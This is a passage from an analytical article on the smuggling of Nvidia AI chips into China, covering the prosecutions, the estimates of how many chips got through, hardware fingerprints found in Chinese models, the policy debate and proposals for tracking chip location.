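Days after Liaw's arrest, two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, surrendered, and the authorities arrested Stanley Yi Zheng. The three allegedly ran a group chat called "GPU Partnership" and in October 2023 ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence for export to China. They are accused of inventing buyers in Thailand. When Kelly drafted a pitch to potential partners, Zheng allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." A supplier's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second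 order for 500 servers also failed. When Gerut wrote in May, the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

In a much smaller case in Florida, prosecutors told the court that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used a fake property company in Tampa and got 400 A100s into China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s. In December 2025 the Justice Department also announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

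These cases give a mixed picture of enforcement. A supplier's ordinary checks stopped the GPU Partnership group twice, but the Super Micro defendants allegedly kept going for more than a year, using warehouses full of dummy servers. Penalty totals don't give a clearer picture. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year to May 2026, but about $347 million of that came from two cases that weren't about smuggled AI chips, against the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials and the chip-design software company Cadence.

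### How many chips have got through

Until 2026, the usual estimate was that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. It came from the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that chips equivalent to a total of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It is 90 per cent confident that the total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Counting in H100-equivalents allows for the greater power of newer chips, and Epoch's list of cases implies that one Blackwell B200 is worth about two and a half H100s.

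Epoch based the figure on two estimates. For the first, it added up publicly alleged diversions, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and discounted them for false reports and for chips that never arrived. It then scaled the result up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely number of chips each one sold, then added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers, which gave 700,000. Reporters can find the dealers because selling these chips is legal in China. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024.

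The two methods roughly agree, but both depend on guesses. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light, a rate it based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it counts four diverted chips for every one in a known case. Nobody knows the real rate. If investigators catch only a tenth, each known chip represents ten, and if they catch four-fifths, each represents 1.25.

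Super Micro accounts for half of Epoch's list of cases and Megaspeed for another 39 per cent, although no prosecutor has charged Megaspeed with anything. The Megaspeed entry comes from press reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 chips and that Nvidia's staff catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch treats the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted, and its simulations allow for the number diverted to be as low as zero. Some may have been in boxes that Megaspeed would not open.

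Epoch estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. The rise came partly from Washington's decisions. The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in about three months after the government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, and black-market demand seemed to fall when the ban ended. SemiAnalysis's later figure, very roughly a million chips, is about twice Epoch's total, perhaps partly because it covers another year of smuggling.

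### Traces of Blackwell in Chinese models

In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs on 12 November 2026, the researcher Will DePue examined publicly downloadable models and concluded that six of them, from four Chinese companies, had begun training on Blackwell chips.

A developer begins training by filling a model with random numbers, which the chips generate from a starting value called a seed. The numbers depend partly on how a chip divides the work among its processor cores. Blackwell's B200 and B300 have 148 usable cores and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, so the same seed can produce different numbers on the two pairs. Training changes the numbers but doesn't entirely erase the original ones. DePue recovered traces of the originals and looked for the combination of seed and hardware that would reproduce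 them.

A search through some 6 trillion combinations will produce some strong matches by luck. DePue calculated that the best of these should reach about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result is from ordinary random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

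| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Estimated Blackwell chips for the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April | 2,000–2,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June | 500–600 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October | 1,100–1,650 |

The sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, shares its seed with Kimi K3 and may be a later version of it. DePue estimated the chip numbers from each model's size and training data, assuming that the models were trained entirely on Blackwell chips. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for the older DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed that it used 2,048.

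The traces are strong evidence that these companies had access to Blackwell chips. They don't show where the chips were, so the chips could have been smuggled or lawfully rented abroad. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), The Information reported a more specific allegation, that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips that had been installed in data centres abroad, had passed inspection there and were then taken apart and shipped to China. Schwartz reported in The Information that by July 2026 BIS was formally investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had access to advanced American chips.

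Alibaba's absence from the list is surprising. The newest of its Qwen models that DePue could read had started training on Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, even though Alibaba had agreed to deposits with Megaspeed for probably tens of thousands of Blackwell chips. Alibaba may have used them to run finished models or to train ones it hasn't released, or Megaspeed may not have delivered them all.

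### Universities in China and companies in California

Chinese universities have been buying restricted chips in much smaller numbers. C4ADS searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56, worth $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Trade records also showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

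The universities' chips cost about $30,000 each, close to what Megaspeed paid per chip for its H100 and H200 servers. Smugglers who took large risks would normally charge much more, and Epoch mentions markups of 50 to 100 per cent. If the recorded prices are accurate, these buyers had little trouble finding a seller.

In November 2026 it emerged that a university on the US trade blacklist had bought H200s (Hindustan Times, *China university buys Nvidia H200 AI chips despite US export restrictions*, 2026). President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales doesn't easily explain the purchase. A Commerce Department official testified that Nvidia had sold none to China by 24 February (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). A blacklisted buyer would also have needed a licence.

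Nvidia considers such purchases too small to matter. According to Tom's Hardware, its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than the military procurement records list. Nobody could build a leading chatbot with 56 chips, but DePue's figures suggest that Chinese companies have trained leading models with 3,000 or fewer. A weapons laboratory running simulations may need only a few dozen.

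On 25 November, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) traced two of Nvidia's customers, RiCloud AI and Aivres, to Chinese owners. Aivres is Megaspeed's main recorded supplier. According to Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026), RiCloud AI runs data centres from San Jose, has a Chinese parent and is an Nvidia preferred partner, and its chief executive graduated from a Chinese military university. Some of the chips were leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes that the US government accuses neither company of wrongdoing.

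Calling Aivres "Chinese-owned" may be an overstatement. Inspur held a 33 per cent stake by November 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Asia Times cites. That stake would be too small to bring Aivres under BIS's suspended rule on companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Nvidia's sales to both companies took place inside the United States, so they were not exports.

### The case for tighter controls

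Some of Nvidia's critics don't think the argument for stronger controls depends on Alice Huang. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips*, asks readers to set Megaspeed aside and argues that official endorsements of Nvidia "cannot wish away the serious security record". Rostoum (2026), in *The Nvidia Scandal Exposes American Blind Spots*, uses the spying allegation to illustrate wider holes in American efforts to keep technology from China. David Feith, a former White House official, had already told the Senate Banking Committee in June that smuggling and loopholes were letting through vast quantities of advanced American AI technology (Feith, 2026). He contrasted this with what he called a historic opportunity for the United States to lead in AI.

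Jack Burnham's article in CyberScoop makes the most practical version of the case. He complains that the law does little about purchases inside the United States, and the CBS findings, published months later, support him. He also wants much more money for enforcing export controls, because the government spent $122 million on it in 2025, about a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case alone. He asks the administration not to drop prosecutions in return for trade concessions from Beijing.

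Congress gave BIS an extra $44 million, Gerut reports, and the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which would double the bureau's workforce. A congressional advisory commission wants to combine BIS, the Treasury's sanctions office and other agencies into a single body. The proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would give members of Congress advance notice of certain chip sales to China and a chance to block them.

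Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, accepts that China's military should not get these chips but opposes most of these bills. *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (Castro 2026), published on the day Jensen Huang resigned, argues that the alleged operation has so far hurt an American company and its shareholders, and that broad new limits would hurt them again while Chinese chipmakers gained. Castro also argues that if Congress could block individual sales, customers could not rely on getting chips even when they met every requirement. He prefers enforcing the existing rules against the people who break them.

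The two men agree about prosecuting smugglers but disagree about how much inconvenience to impose on everybody else. On that question, the evidence offers some support for Burnham's position. The alleged smugglers in these cases posed as legitimate buyers, using false certificates, invented end users and a respectable-looking website, so enforcers can't single them out until someone has checked the legitimate buyers too.

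### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Jensen Huang argues that America is better off if China depends on chips designed in the United States than if it goes without them. He used this argument in 2025 to persuade President Trump to lift the ban on the H20, according to Phenomenal World (2025). In this view, a country leads in technology by having everyone build on its products, and customers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, giving it money to improve its chips.

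Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration called the H20 decision "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Internet Governance Project (2026), that side argues that Chinese AI could provide a decisive military advantage in a direct conflict with the United States, and that America should use its leverage in computing power. Chips are more immediately useful to the buyer than the buyer's dependence is to the seller, because Nvidia can withhold the next generation but can't take back chips it has already sold.

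Beijing has made the dependence argument hard to test. It reportedly told state-funded data centres in November 2025 to use domestic chips, and in January 2026 it discouraged purchases of the H200, as Castro notes. Washington had permitted H200 sales to China, but Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from them, according to the newsletter AI Central. Huawei planned to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion.

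Nvidia can read these figures as proof that earlier restrictions pushed China towards Huawei, while its opponents can read them as proof that Beijing wants independence whatever America sells. The opponents' reading seems stronger for 2026, because China turned the H200 away after the United States had offered it. That doesn't show what Beijing would have done if the United States had never imposed controls.

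Chinese developers still want Nvidia's products. DeepSeek's V4 models show signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but a Huawei chip can run them for users. If that pattern is common, China depends on American chips mainly for training and is replacing them first in everyday use, where most of the long-term sales would be. Legal H20 sales also seem to have taken some business from smugglers in 2025, which modestly supports the case for selling weaker chips openly.

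Procurement records found by C4ADS and The New York Times suggest that institutions with military ties have been looking for American chips, which undercuts another of Jensen Huang's claims. He argued that China's military would avoid these chips, much as the United States distrusts Chinese hardware.

### Whether the leaks defeat the controls

The Substrate's *How banned AI chips end up in China* takes a position between these camps, arguing that smuggling is serious but does not defeat the controls. Epoch's figures can be used to test this claim.

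Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about a third of China's total computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. On that estimate, China has roughly 9 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and would have about 6 per cent without smuggling. Even at the top of Epoch's range, its share would be only around 13 per cent. A country of China's size and wealth would almost certainly have bought far more if it could, so the controls seem to have kept its share low.

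But a national share matters less if a few thousand chips are enough to train a leading model. DePue's best estimates for the five training runs total 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwell chips. At Epoch's conversion rate, that is at most about 23,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5 per cent of the central smuggling estimate. If the US stopped nine-tenths of the smuggling, the remaining chips would still be enough for all five runs.

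But developers need chips for more than the final training run. They use many more to test ideas that fail, and more still to serve the public. DePue himself thinks the four companies' total spending on controlled chips is probably in the billions of dollars. So the controls are much better at limiting how many models Chinese companies can develop, and how many people can use them, than at preventing any particular model from existing. That may be fairly satisfactory to people who worry about economic competition, but not to those who worry that a single very capable model will reach the military.

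CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), by the China specialists William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, warned during the first days of the scandal that responses "must be grounded in evidence". Much of the evidence has very wide margins of error. At the low end of Epoch's range for smuggling, investigators already know about most of it, and prosecuting the known networks would nearly end it. At the high end, China gets more computing power from smugglers than from lawful purchases and its own factories combined, and no realistic number of prosecutions would be enough.

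### Renting abroad: a harm or a form of leverage

None of these estimates includes the large number of chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The 36,000 Blackwell chips that ByteDance arranged to use in Malaysia would count as about 90,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a seventh of Epoch's central estimate of all chips smuggled into China.

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act consider this clearly harmful. Castro calls their concern legitimate but worries that a broad law would burden ordinary international cloud services.

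Renting arguably also gives the United States leverage. A chip in Malaysia stays within reach of American law and of a government that wants good relations with Washington. If the United States decides that a customer has become dangerous, it can order the data center operator to cut off access, which it cannot do for chips in Shanghai. Rental contracts also record who used how much computing power and for how long, while smugglers try to avoid creating such records.

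The November restrictions tested the argument, because data centres with large Chinese customers must now get a licence by February or risk losing future supplies. The leverage was real against the data centres' owners but weaker against their tenants. A company that has finished training a model abroad can copy it home over a network in hours, and a later order to switch off the chips won't bring it back. Such leverage works better on a company that needs the chips every day to serve its users than on one that rents them for three months to train a model.

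Using this leverage may also weaken it, because Chinese developers who can't rent Blackwell chips have more reason to buy smuggled ones, as buyers apparently did when the H20 disappeared in 2025. All five of DePue's estimated training runs would probably have exceeded the new rule's threshold if they took place in a single overseas data centre. So if the next few models from DeepSeek and Moonshot still show signs of training on new Blackwell chips, and no licences have been granted, the most likely explanation will be smuggling or rental inside the United States.

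### Whether tracking the chips would work

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have security features that help verify their location. C4ADS also wants checks on users after the sale, and the CBS investigation illustrates why. Experts told CBS reporters that "labyrinthine chains of custody" made it hard to know how many sensitive chips had reached China, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia sells advanced AI chips to US firms owned by Chinese companies* (2026).

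The best-known proposal limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a message, since a smuggler can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light. A trusted computer sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a computer in Singapore gets the reply within five thousandths of a second of sending the message, the chip must be within 500 kilometres, which includes Johor. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 thousandths. The method does not need satellite positioning, which works badly inside a data centre and is easy to fake.

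This would have been useful in several of the known cases. Dummy servers that may satisfy a human inspector can't sign a message. The chips that DeepSeek allegedly obtained passed inspection before anyone moved them, and regular electronic checks afterwards would have revealed that they were gone. Human inspections can also fail, and Epoch's list of smuggled chips includes 2,400 from a broker whose order was big enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia's own staff.

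A chip that is switched off can't respond, though, which is a serious gap. The chips in Megaspeed's unopened boxes wouldn't have responded whether they were in Malaysia or on a ship. Regulators could treat a long period without a response as a warning and send someone to look, but they would need enough inspectors and the owner's permission to open the box. The system also wouldn't easily cover the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China, since their owners have no reason to install an update that reports them.

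Nvidia has opposed building remote "kill switches" into its chips, arguing that hackers could use them too. A location check is a milder measure, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that would let data-centre owners monitor their own chips. Optional software is unlikely to catch an owner who is part of a smuggling scheme. Nvidia also argues that smuggled systems work badly without its support, and told Gerut that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure". But buyers have paid more than $1 billion in three months, so they evidently expect the machines to work.

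Tracking might also reduce Nvidia's legal sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls in Washington for tracking features. Beijing would probably use a mandatory tracker as another reason to buy from Huawei. That would matter to those who want China to depend on American technology, but hardly at all to those who would rather not sell it the chips.

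Even a perfect tracker would have confirmed only that the servers Alibaba rented were in Malaysia. It could not have identified the customer or the purpose, which the November rule now makes the data centre responsible for knowing. Cheaper methods could help investigate smuggling in the meantime. Reporters have already identified servers in China by their serial numbers, and BIS could require manufacturers to record every resale by serial number. These records would not stop a determined smuggler, but investigators could use them to decide which customer to question first.
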